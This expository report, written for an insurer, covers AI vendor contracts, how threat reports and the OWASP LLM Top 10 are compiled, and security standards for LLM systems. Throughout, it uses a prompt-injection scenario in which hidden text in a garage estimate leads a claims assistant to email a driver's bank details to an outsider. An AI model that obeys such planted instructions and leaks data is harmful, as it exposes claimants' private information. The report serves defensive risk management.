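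Customer approval may be hard to arrange. A vendor that serves five insurers from one installation can't easily run five model versions, and one insurer's refusal could delay a security improvement for the other four. The vendor might instead offer a test environment with the new version for a few weeks, and a right to leave the contract if that version fails the insurer's tests. The insurer could run the same set of malicious emails against both versions and compare the results.

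### Putting the division in a contract

Neither scheme obliges suppliers to do anything. CoSAI acknowledges that its framework sets no penalties and leaves liability and remedies to regulation and contracts. The deploying firm may have to pay first. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline had to pay $812.02. According to CoSAI, the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. A deploying firm will find it hard to recover such a payment from a supplier unless their contract provides for it.

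The Cloud Security Alliance lists terms every service agreement should contain, including change management, logging, incident communication, audit rights, termination and data privacy. For customers, it adds financial remedies, indemnities and insurance requirements. The insurer has a contract only with the vendor, so the vendor must obtain matching rights from the model provider before it can pass them on.

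Notice periods can shrink as they pass down the supply chain. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. If a vendor spends 40 of those days adapting and testing its product, the insurer has 20 left for its own tests. A promise about retirement also gives little protection against changes to a model that keeps its name, so the contract should require the vendor to request a fixed version. Breach notices can be delayed in the same way. If the model provider has 72 hours to tell the vendor and the vendor then has 72 hours to tell the insurer, six days can pass before the insurer hears of a leak.

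Audit rights let the insurer check that the vendor does what it promised, but they rarely extend to the model provider. CSA advises customers to examine how the vendor vets its own suppliers and to spot-check the evidence, rather than assess every company in the chain. The contract should state which log fields the insurer receives, how quickly it gets them during an incident and what happens to them when the contract ends.

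An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, and a liability cap limits what a party can owe. A 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms excluded indirect losses and generally limited each side's liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's indemnity for customers covered claims that its service or the model's output infringed intellectual property, but not claims from people whose data an attacker had extracted.

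Suppose the insurer pays the vendor €200,000 a year, the vendor pays the model provider €30,000 a year, and both contracts cap liability at 12 months' fees. A leak of 20,000 claim files costs the insurer €50 per file, or €1 million. The insurer can recover at most €200,000 from the vendor, which can recover at most €30,000 from the model provider. The insurer therefore bears at least 80% of the loss, even if the vendor caused all of it. A customer can ask for a separate, higher cap for data breaches, but this will help only if the vendor has the money or insurance to pay.

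### What DORA requires in the contract

DORA makes part of this negotiation a legal requirement for EU financial firms. Under Article 28, the insurer remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, however much work it outsources. It must keep a register of its ICT contracts, vet suppliers before signing and be able to end a contract if, for example, a supplier proves weak at protecting data. It also needs an exit plan for services that support a critical or important function.

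Article 29 requires the insurer, before signing a contract for a critical or important function, to consider whether it could easily replace the vendor. If the vendor may subcontract, the insurer must also consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the service. The model provider will often be one of those subcontractors. If an insurer buys its claims, marketing and personnel tools from three vendors that all depend on the same model, the model provider's failure could affect all three tools.

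Article 30 requires every ICT contract to describe the service, state where the supplier processes data, protect that data and guarantee its return. The supplier must help during an incident, either free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand. Contracts for critical or important functions need further clauses, including precise performance targets, notice of developments that could materially affect the service, and rights of access, inspection and audit for the insurer and its regulator. The insurer has to decide whether the claims assistant supports such a function. An assistant that handles most claims probably does, while one that only sorts mail may not.

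These rules do not settle everything in the CSA list. DORA does not mention model versions, and a vendor could argue that a new version that is just as fast and available has no material effect on the service, even if it is easier to trick. A supplementary EU regulation from 2025 requires suppliers to give advance notice of material changes to subcontracting for critical or important functions, but a new version from the same model provider may not count as such a change. DORA also does not set liability caps or require indemnities. The insurer needs to address model changes explicitly in the contract and negotiate liability caps and indemnities separately.

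### What the insurer's own policies cover

The insurer also buys its own liability and cyber cover from other underwriters, and this could pay for losses above the vendor's cap. Older policies often do not mention AI, so whether they cover a loss depends on their general wording. For example, a cyber policy might require "unauthorised access". In the claims case, the attacker never logged in, and the assistant sent the bank details from an account with valid permission. The insurer could reasonably argue that this was unauthorised access, and the underwriter could reasonably argue that it was not.

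Some underwriters have started to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a US underwriter, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, so it could remove cover for a claim that the board failed to oversee the assistant.

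Specialist cover is also available from Armilla, which in 2025 launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. That would suit a claims assistant that starts making more errors after an update, but it may not help with an attack through a weakness that was there from the start. Before renewing its policies, the insurer should describe the hidden-instruction attack to each underwriter and get a written answer on whether the policy covers it. It should ask the vendor to do the same, because a vendor's promise to pay €1 million is worth little if the vendor's own policy excludes AI.

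### Objections to the frameworks

Suppliers help to write these rules. CoSAI's document lists employees of Intel, Meta and Cisco among its contributors, and people from Google, Amazon and Anthropic among its reviewers. All the employers listed are technology companies, with no bank, insurer or hospital among them. The content is less one-sided than that list suggests, because it makes model providers accountable for their models' susceptibility to prompt injection, which a supplier trying to avoid blame would be unlikely to propose. But the framework attaches no consequences to this accountability, so suppliers risk little by accepting it. A customer can use the division of tasks as a starting point and have its own lawyers write the liability clauses.

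The frameworks are not binding by themselves, but the parties can make them so by attaching a completed responsibility table to the contract and making failure to perform a task a breach. Even without that, a table that both sides have filled in exposes disagreements before an incident. It is less clear that the table speeds up the response. CoSAI claims that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents", but offers no results from organisations that have tried the framework.

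Small customers have the hardest problem because they usually get the vendor's standard terms, whereas a large insurer can threaten to take its business elsewhere. A small firm also lacks the resources to follow CoSAI's implementation plan, which includes forming a committee of an executive sponsor and five layer leads and updating vendor contracts within a month.

A vendor that wants to sell to EU financial firms for critical functions has to offer the clauses in Article 30 of DORA, and may find it easier to put them in its standard contract than to negotiate each time. The smallest insurers fall outside DORA and can't insist on these clauses. They can still compare vendors' existing terms and ask for a completed copy of CSA's questionnaire, whose current version has 320 questions, according to Bregkou.

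A small firm can also apply some protections without a supplier's consent. It creates the assistant's database account, so it can limit access to open claims and exclude bank details. If a vendor will not give notice of model changes, the firm can block the assistant from sending email and have a handler send every reply.

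## How threat-landscape reports are made and what their figures show

Many firms use threat-landscape reports to decide which attacks to spend money on first. These reports describe, count or rank threats over a stated period. Their publishers use very different data, so a figure that looks like a measure of danger may instead reflect how worried security staff are or what attackers claim to have done.

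### Five kinds of data

Some reports count incidents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, based its *Threat Landscape 2025* on 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. An incident count includes only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded. If the claims assistant sends a driver's bank details to a stranger and nobody finds out, the leak will not appear in any count.

Other reports rank threats by expert vote, as OWASP did for its first lists of LLM risks. A vote can include threats that have not yet caused a public incident, and it draws on what practitioners learned in investigations they can't publish. But voters influence each other. Someone who has read in two successive editions that prompt injection is the top risk may rank it first for that reason.

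A technique catalogue describes attackers' methods without counting how often they use them. The best-known one for AI is MITRE ATLAS, published by a US non-profit, which groups methods by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage. In ATLAS terms, the white text in the garage's estimate is an indirect prompt injection, and emailing the bank details out is exfiltration through an agent's tool. The insurer's security team can use the catalogue to trace an attack from the first email to the stolen data and look for steps it could interrupt. ATLAS also has case studies, but some of them describe attacks that researchers staged, so the number of case studies doesn't measure how common an attack is.

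Security vendors publish telemetry, the data their products collect from customers. It is plentiful and recent, but it covers only those customers and only what the product can detect. For example, an email filter can count the messages it blocked but not the ones it missed. Vendors also have an incentive to make threats look large, because that helps them sell their products.

Model providers report on customers who misused their models. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. A provider can read the attackers' prompts, which outsiders can't, but it can't see attackers who use another company's model. Outsiders can rarely check a provider's account. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often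 several per second. Such reports mostly cover attacks that use LLMs, not attacks on a firm's own LLM systems.

### How OWASP collected and sorted its records

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, published in August, combines two of these kinds of data. Hundreds of practitioners voted, as before, and for the first time the project also checked their votes against 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that in three years this was the first time there had been enough data to influence the ranking. The risks on the first list had been purely theoretical.

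The list's 7,714 records come from two types of database that record different things, though most accounts call them all incidents. A vulnerability record usually describes a flaw found in a product, even if no attacker ever used it. A harm database records events, often from news stories, and these need not involve a flaw in the usual sense. A chatbot that invents a refund policy can end up in a harm database because it makes a good news story. But if the claims assistant follows a hidden instruction and a handler deletes the draft reply without telling anyone, neither database is likely to record it.

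Vulnerability databases also have gaps. OSVDB's *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015) responded to a news story about a "surge" in SQL injection flaws. The story's figures came from a US government database that relies on CVE, the standard public list of software flaws. CVE does not promise to include every disclosed flaw, so a rise in the count can mean that its editors recorded more of the existing flaws. OSVDB ran a rival database and had a reason to point this out, but CVE's managers acknowledge the limitation.

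The project next built automated classifiers to read and sort the records. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and the other 1,075, about 14%, were excluded. Excluding them changes little if they were a random selection, but if short, vague records are more common for one type of risk, that risk will rank too low.

Classification is also difficult because one event can belong in several categories. In the insurer's example, prompt injection was the cause, excessive agency made the damage possible, and disclosure of sensitive data was the result. If a classifier assigns only one label per record and usually picks the result, because that is what the record describes in most detail, prompt injection will look rarer than it is.

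Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly distort the count of a rare category. Suppose that 200 of the 6,639 records really involve prompt injection. The classifier finds 80% of them, which is 160, and wrongly gives the same label to 2% of the other 6,439, which is 129. The published count would be 289, almost half of it wrong. An overall accuracy figure would not show this, so a reader needs the error rate for each category.

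### How the weights decide the ranks

The vote counts for about 75% of the final result and the incident data for about 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' judgement. They said that a 25% weight lets the data move a risk by a tier when it differs widely from the vote. These reasons support favouring the vote, but they don't explain why the split is 75/25 rather than 70/30 or 80/20.

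Small changes in the split can alter the order. In this invented example, each risk has a score out of 100 from the voters and another from the incident data:

| | Votes | Incidents | Result at 75/25 | Result at 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 100 | 10 | 77.5 | 73 |
| Risk B | 70 | 90 | 75 | 76 |

Risk A ranks first when the vote has a weight of 75% and the incident data 25%, but risk B ranks first at 70/30, even though the votes and incident data are the same. At 75/25, one point in the vote counts as much as three in the incident data, so A's 30-point lead in the vote is equivalent to 90 points in the incident data and outweighs B's 80-point lead there. The two risks tie when the vote's weight is about 72.7%.

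The result also depends on whether the publisher applies the weights to ranks or to scores. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have been outside the top ten on incidents alone. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection's weighted average would have been at best 3.5 (three quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 11). Sensitive information disclosure is second on the list, and the vote and the incidents broadly agreed about it. If it was second in both, its average rank would have been 2, which would have put it first. Prompt injection is first on the actual list, which suggests that OWASP combined scores of some kind and that prompt injection had a large lead in the vote.

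A publisher can show how much a ranking depends on its weights by printing it under several different weights. A security team can be fairly confident in a risk's position if it stays third whether the vote counts for 60% or 90%, but the exact position means little if it moves between fourth and eighth.

### The 2026 ranking

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Example in the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
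| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A hidden instruction in a garage's estimate |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply that contains another driver's bank details |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | An email connector that can delete messages |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A connector that an attacker has tampered with |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Corrupted examples in the model's training data |
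| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | An email that sends the assistant into a costly loop |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A summary that gives the wrong policy limit |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A reply that reveals the vendor's standing instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A search for similar claims that returns a restricted file |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | A handler's screen that runs code from the model's answer |

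Excessive agency, unbounded consumption and misinformation rose in the ranking, and improper output handling fell. The other six risks are in the same order as in 2025, and some have new numbers only because other risks moved past them. Supply chain attacks moved from third to fourth in this way, so their lower rank is not evidence that they became less dangerous.

Excessive agency has the best evidence for its rise. OWASP's announcement (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who says expert judgement and the incident record match most clearly on this risk. Zenity backs the list and sells security for agents, but other accounts also describe a close match. Jeremy London of Keeper Security gave ReversingLabs a likely reason for the rise, which is that most LLM applications were chat windows or single-step tools when the list began, but by 2026 many could use files and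 other systems over several steps. The match is weaker evidence than it would be if the two sources were independent, because practitioners read about incidents before they vote.

Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, doubts the ranking of excessive agency because an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own flaws. His objection applies to one remedy, limiting what agents may do, but it does not show that excessive agency causes less harm than OWASP's sources suggest.

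Misinformation rose in the ranking because of the incident data. It was near the top in the incident record even though voters put it near the bottom, which Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes as the widest gap on the list. In the claims assistant, misinformation can cause harm without an attacker. The model misreads a policy and writes in its summary that the damage is not covered, so a handler rejects a valid claim. Practitioners may overlook such cases because security teams think mainly about attackers. The harm database may also contain many of them because a confident wrong answer is easy to see and report.

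Unbounded consumption, by contrast, moved up the ranking because of practitioners' votes, according to Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, each of which may cost money. An insurer that pays for every call to the model would see these costs on its bill, which may be why voters took more notice of this risk.

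Improper output handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, although OWASP widened the category to include problems such as screens that automatically load links from a model's answer. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, says it fell because the other risks became more urgent. A firm whose software runs whatever code the model returns still has as serious a problem as it did in 2025.

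OWASP also widened or redefined several other categories. Prompt injection now covers instructions hidden in images and audio, and "system prompt leakage" became "hidden context exposure", which includes descriptions of the model's tools and any documents the application fetched. Differences between the 2025 and 2026 lists therefore combine changes in the threats, the definitions and the method. Misinformation might have risen two places even if models had made as many mistakes in both years, because 2026 was the first time anyone counted them for the list.

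The list is also limited in scope, because OWASP intends it for models that serve as components inside an application. A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers models that use tools and keep a memory between sessions. The insurer needs both lists because its claims assistant works as a component when it reads documents and as an agent when it sends emails.

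Others can also introduce errors when they retell the results after publication. Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list, but it climbed three places and unbounded consumption climbed four. Infosecurity Magazine described the entries that moved up as the fastest-growing threats, but a change in rank can't show how fast a threat is growing. Mend.io concludes that the most expensive failures are those without an attacker. However, the incident record, as these accounts describe it, covers how often failures happen rather than what they cost, and many wrong answers may cost less than one stolen database.

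### Whether good defences explain the missing incidents

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low place in the incident record to a "defense effect". Teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. This could well be right, since counting only successful attacks makes a well-defended danger look small.

The low count could have several other explanations. The classifiers may have filed injections under the resulting harm. Victims may not have noticed the attacks, because the logs can look normal. Vendors that run their own service can fix a weakness without publishing anything. Criminals may also have made little use of injection so far, because stolen passwords and forged invoices still work.

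The insurer would act differently depending on which explanation is correct. If defences are holding back frequent attacks, relaxing them would be dangerous. If criminals are not yet interested, the insurer has some time and could use it to narrow the assistant's permissions before buying another filter. If victims aren't noticing attacks, better logs should come first.

Some of OWASP's other findings fit poorly with the defence explanation. Firms also work hard to prevent leaks of personal data, yet sensitive information disclosure is prominent in the incident record, so effort alone does not keep a risk out of the record. Excessive agency ranks high on both measures, which suggests that many firms have not limited what a manipulated model can do. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, the defence effect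 must come from protections outside the model, and the rise of excessive agency makes it doubtful that these are widespread.

Better data could settle the question, and the most useful missing figure is the number of attempts. Vendors of email assistants, for example, could publish how many malicious instructions arrived, how many the model followed and how many then caused harm. If OWASP's explanation is right, attempts should be common everywhere, with far more successes against weakly defended systems than against strong ones. If attempts were rare even against undefended systems, the explanation would be wrong.

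Researchers could also set up decoys. A fake insurer with a public claims address, an unprotected AI assistant and invented bank details would receive prompt injections if criminals were sending them widely. A decoy would miss attacks aimed at a particular company, so a low count would be weaker evidence that attacks are rare than a high count would be that they are common.

Testing the labels would take less work. Two people could reread 500 randomly chosen records and mark every cause they find, instead of assigning each record a single category. If they found prompt injection in many records that the classifiers had filed under disclosure or excessive agency, the way records were classified would explain much of the gap between votes and incidents. Investigators could look for unnoticed attacks by searching the old logs of a random sample of firms for hidden instructions that the assistant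 obeyed.

Until someone does this work, the defence effect is a reasonable guess. Invicti treats it as established when it tells readers that low counts mean the defences are working. If a high count shows that prompt injection is dangerous and a low count shows that people are defending against it well, no count could lower its rank. David C's argument is a better reason to keep prompt injection near the top, because it depends on how models process text and not on the incident record.

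### What ENISA's incident counts measure

Incident counts also don't measure disruption. In ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2025*, 77% of recorded incidents were distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a website with traffic to make it unavailable. Hacktivists, who attack for political reasons, carried out most of these attacks, but only about 2% of hacktivist incidents disrupted a service.

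Hacktivists want publicity and often announce their targets online, which makes their attacks easy to count. Someone who copies an insurer's claim files to sell them has good reason to hide the theft, so it is less likely to be counted. An insurer that divided its security budget according to ENISA's incident shares would spend three quarters of it on defending against distributed denial-of-service attacks, most of which its customers would never notice.

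The same report attributes about 60% of initial intrusions to phishing. This is consistent with the 77%, which is a share of all recorded incidents rather than of initial intrusions. A board paper that cites both figures without explaining this difference may confuse readers.

### Where the figure for AI-supported phishing came from

ENISA also wrote that, by early 2025, AI-supported phishing campaigns reportedly made up more than 80% of observed social engineering activity worldwide. Social engineering means tricking people into handing over access or money. The figure did not come from ENISA's 4,875 incidents, as the word "reportedly" indicates.

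The closest match to ENISA's claim is a March 2025 report from KnowBe4, a company that sells email security and anti-phishing training for staff. KnowBe4 found some use of AI in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed from mid-September 2024 to mid-February 2025. If this report is the source, ENISA's claim is considerably broader than the original finding, because it covers all observed social engineering worldwide, including phone calls and text messages, rather than just phishing emails caught by one company's products.

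The original figure is also hard to interpret, since "some use of AI" could mean anything from a fully automated campaign to a spelling check by a chatbot. In 2023, Egress, an email security company that KnowBe4 bought the following year, warned that AI detectors would work unreliably or not at all on 71.4% of the phishing emails it studied, because the messages were too short. Detection methods may have improved since, but without a published error rate, readers can't rely on a figure as precise as 82.6%.

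ENISA's sources are also worth checking because some references may be faulty. In early 2026 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that researchers at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences had found 26 faulty references among 492 footnotes in an ENISA report, including links to pages that did not exist. ENISA acknowledged shortcomings and said it had used AI for minor editing. Most of the footnotes were sound, but readers could not have identified the faulty ones without checking.

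AI-supported phishing may still be common, since criminals have obvious reasons to use a tool that writes fluent text in any language. But even if the 80% figure were correct, the insurer could not use it to judge whether these emails fool more people than the old ones did. For the clerk who handles payments, that success rate matters much more than who or what wrote the email.

### The withdrawn paper on AI and ransomware

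*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from April 2025, attributed 80.83% of about 2,800 ransomware attacks to attackers who use AI. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management wrote the paper with staff of Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk.

In the autumn of 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many ransomware groups, publicly attacked the paper, saying it gave no evidence for its claim that almost every major group used AI. The paper also listed Emotet, an old piece of malware, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, was equally dismissive. MIT Sloan then took the paper down and said its authors were revising it in response to recent comments.

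The missing evidence was the main fault, but the counting method was also a problem. The 80.83% includes every attack by a group that supposedly used AI, whether or not AI played a part in that attack. If a group carried out 500 attacks and used a chatbot once, to translate a ransom note, all 500 would count as AI-driven. Because a few large groups carry out much of the world's ransomware, a handful of doubtful labels could change the percentage substantially.

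Beaumont also objected to the authors' commercial ties to Safe Security, whose business benefits from fear of AI attacks. A commercial interest is a reason to ask for the list of attacks and the evidence for each label, though it does not make a number false, and vendors often have data that nobody else can collect. In this case, critics could not find the evidence for the labels.

The withdrawal leaves the 80.83% figure without support. It does not show how much ransomware involves AI, and the true share could be rising quickly. A withdrawn paper can still influence readers because the articles and sales presentations that quoted it stay online.

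### Questions to ask about a figure

Suppose a salesperson tells the insurer that attacks on AI assistants rose by 300% in a year. The insurer's security team could ask the following questions:

- **What did the publisher count?** An attempt that a filter blocked, a flaw that a researcher found and a theft of claim files are very different events, and all three might count as an "attack".
- **How many were there, and out of how many systems?** A rise from 50 attacks on 500 assistants to 200 attacks on 2,000 is an increase of 300%, but each assistant is no more likely to be attacked than before.
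- **Who decided that an attack involved AI, and how often were they wrong?** If software did the sorting, someone should have checked a sample by hand.
- **Did the definition or the method change during the year?** A vendor that taught its product to recognise hidden text in March will find more of it in April.
- **Where did the number first appear?** The team should follow it back to whoever collected the data, and check that the original describes the same thing, place and period.
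- **What did the publisher leave out?** Records that were too vague to sort, customers who don't report and attacks that nobody noticed can all change the result.
- **Would a different number change the decision?** If the claims assistant can email bank details to any address, the insurer should fix that whether attacks rose by 300% or by 30%.

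## What the security standards require and when they bind

Once the insurer knows which threats matter most, it has to decide how much protection the claims assistant needs. At least eight published standards and frameworks could help, but most are voluntary and three are still drafts. They also work at different levels. One might require a yearly risk review, while another requires limits on what a particular account can do. OWASP's list of LLM risks ranks dangers but sets no requirements, so it is not a standard.

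### Standards that require a process

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI. Both standards describe a management system, meaning the policies, roles and regular checks a firm uses to run part of its work.

Under ISO/IEC 27001, the insurer first decides which parts of its business the management system covers. It then assesses the risks, chooses controls and compares them with 93 reference controls in an annex, giving a reason for each one it leaves out. Afterwards it has to audit itself, report the results to management and correct what went wrong. If the claims assistant is in scope, the insurer has to assess the risk that a malicious email makes it leak bank details, but the standard does not prescribe a response.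 One insurer could block all outgoing email and another could accept the risk, and both could conform, provided each followed its own method and the risk owner approved the result.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure. The proposed European edition, *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is open to any organisation that provides or uses products or services containing AI, so the insurer, the vendor and the model provider could all adopt it. A firm must assess what its AI systems could do to people as well as to the business. The insurer, for instance, would have to consider the driver whose valid claim a handler rejects because of a wrong summary. Security is only one of the standard's subjects, so a vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weak evidence that its product can resist a hidden instruction.

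### Requirements for the AI system itself

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is more concrete. ETSI is a European standards body that began in telecommunications. The trade association techUK traces the standard's origins in techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* to a UK government code of practice and to guidelines from the UK and US cyber security agencies. Its 13 principles follow an AI system through five phases:

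| Phase | Principles | Example for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Record the business need and the security risks before deciding to build |
| Secure development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test | Keep an inventory that shows which systems the assistant connects to |
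| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected people | Explain to users how the assistant uses and stores their data |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates; 12. Monitor behaviour | Log what the assistant and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Delete claim data and settings when the assistant retires |

ETSI assigns most provisions to named roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, so the model provider and the vendor are both Developers. System Operators deploy or maintain a system, in their own infrastructure or as a service for someone else. The insurer is a System Operator, and so is the vendor if it runs the installation. Data Custodians control data access and integrity, so the insurer is the Data Custodian for the claims database. Claims handlers are End-users.

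The last role, Affected Entities, covers people and technologies that AI systems do "not directly" affect. This is probably a drafting error, since it would exclude the driver whose claim the assistant summarises. Another weakness is that many provisions apply to Developers and System Operators together. Both must have a tested incident plan, for example, but ETSI does not specify who leads when an incident involves both, so the insurer still needs a responsibility table in its contract.

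In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The standard requires System Operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them, so the insurer could comply without reading its logs. The insurer must also test the assistant before deployment, but the standard only recommends using independent testers. Another recommendation is that Developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The insurer should make this a duty in the vendor's contract, because one of its main worries is that the model will change while the product is in use.

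In October 2026, after about four years of work, ISO and IEC published *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (ISO/IEC 27090), guidance on attacks for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page by an independent consultancy, it covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. Each gets about a page on how it works, what harm it can do, and how to detect and limit it. The insurer's security team could use the guidance on prompt injection to check the vendor's account of its defences.

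The consultancy's main criticism is that the guidance focuses on deliberate attacks and largely ignores accidents, design flaws and insiders. A muddled reply that sends one driver's bank details to another would therefore get little attention, even though the claimant suffers the same harm as in an attack. The insurer needs its general risk process to cover such cases.

### Older frameworks adapted to AI

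The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting two of its existing documents to AI and has finished neither. The first, the Cyber AI Profile, builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary set of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve. The framework groups these under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Most outcomes are general, such as giving staff security training, and the profile adds advice on what each one means when AI is involved.

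Megas and colleagues consider every outcome under three focus areas. "Secure" covers the firm's own AI systems, "Thwart" covers attackers' use of AI, and "Defend" covers using AI to protect the firm. For example, a security team might use a model to sort thousands of alerts and pick out the few that matter. For many outcomes, the advice is simply that standard cyber security practices apply.

Each outcome also has a proposed priority from 1 to 3 in each focus area. Firms should usually start with priority 1 (high), then move on to priority 2 (moderate). Priority 3 is "foundational", meaning generally important but less urgent. These examples show how the priorities vary:

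| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train all staff in security | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit and review access permissions | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Understand legal and contractual duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Maintain incident response plans | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Legal duties get their highest priority under "Defend" partly because AI tools can help staff check compliance, so the table does not rank a firm's own legal risks. Megas and colleagues call the priorities subjective and expect firms to adjust them. For example, an insurer whose assistant can email strangers has good reason to raise the priority of incident plans from 3.

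Megas and colleagues took comments on this preliminary draft until 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) records calls at a workshop that month for consistent AI terms and for help such as worked use cases. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, and its *Cyber SI Profile* still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments".

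The second adaptation concerns SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular situation. It can reword a control, fill in a blank (such as how often to review accounts) or add an explanation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes overlays for five uses: LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The claims assistant would need at least the overlays for LLM assistants and single agents.

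"Super Intelligence" appears in that title because an executive order of 29 September 2026 required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with that term. It does not mean that the overlays are for unusually powerful systems. NIST renamed the project, previously called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, on 20 October. The Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile for the same reason. Earlier documents keep their old titles, so anyone searching for this guidance needs to try both names.

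Only the overlay for predictive AI has any draft text. In an annotated outline from January, NIST (2026) said it planned to publish drafts of that overlay and an overview by the fiscal quarter that ended in June, and to finish the whole series in 2027. In late October the project page still listed nothing newer than the outline. The outline's examples, software that predicts equipment failures and software that screens job applicants, are not much like an agent that reads email and calls tools.

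The outline shows how an overlay would work, using a table of the changes NIST would make to 11 sample controls. NIST would add explanation to all 11 and fill in a blank in one, but would not change the requirements themselves. This suggests that most conventional controls still apply to AI, though agents may need bigger changes than predictive models do.

NIST intends to link the controls to its own classification of attacks on AI, which is also under revision. NIST (2026) released a draft of the new edition on 9 November. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. It will give NIST better material for the agent overlay, but NIST may also need to redo some of the links.

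The AI Controls Matrix also extends the Cloud Security Alliance's older catalogue of controls for cloud services. A firm that already uses the cloud catalogue can keep those controls and add the AI ones. According to Bregkou, 13 controls deal specifically with protecting models. Another control is a service bill of materials, which lists the service's components. For the claims assistant, this list should show which firm wrote the email connector. Unlike the overlays for LLM assistants and agents, the matrix is available now.

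### Certificates and current status

A firm can get certified against three of these seven documents. A certificate covers only the scope written on it, which might not include the claims assistant.

| Document | Addressed to | Certification | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Any organisation | Yes | Published, 2022 edition |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that provide or use AI | Yes | Published in 2023, European edition in preparation |
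| ETSI EN 304 223 | Mainly Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians | No scheme in the standard, but ETSI has a separate specification for assessing conformance | Published in December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Organisations that develop or use AI | No, guidance only | Published in October 2026 |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Organisations that use or develop AI, or face AI-enabled attacks | No | Preliminary draft |
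| NIST SP 800-53 overlays | Users and developers of AI that already have a security programme | No | Outline for predictive AI only |
| AI Controls Matrix | Five roles, from cloud provider to AI customer | Yes, or self-assessment | Version 1.1, published in July 2026 |

### Four approaches to limiting permissions

Four of these documents address the same problem, an assistant that can do more than its task requires.

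ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that an AI system's permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". For each connector, the insurer can therefore check whether the assistant needs the permission and whether anyone has assessed its risk.

In the Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues advise firms to treat AI systems separately from other users and devices on the network, with their own permission policies, and to give agents only the permissions their role needs. They also recommend a unique, traceable identity for each AI system, so the insurer should not let the assistant log in to the claims database with a handler's account. The framework already includes permission reviews, but the specific advice to review agents' privileges periodically appears only under "Defend", where it concerns agents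 that protect the firm, so an insurer that read only the "Secure" column could miss it.

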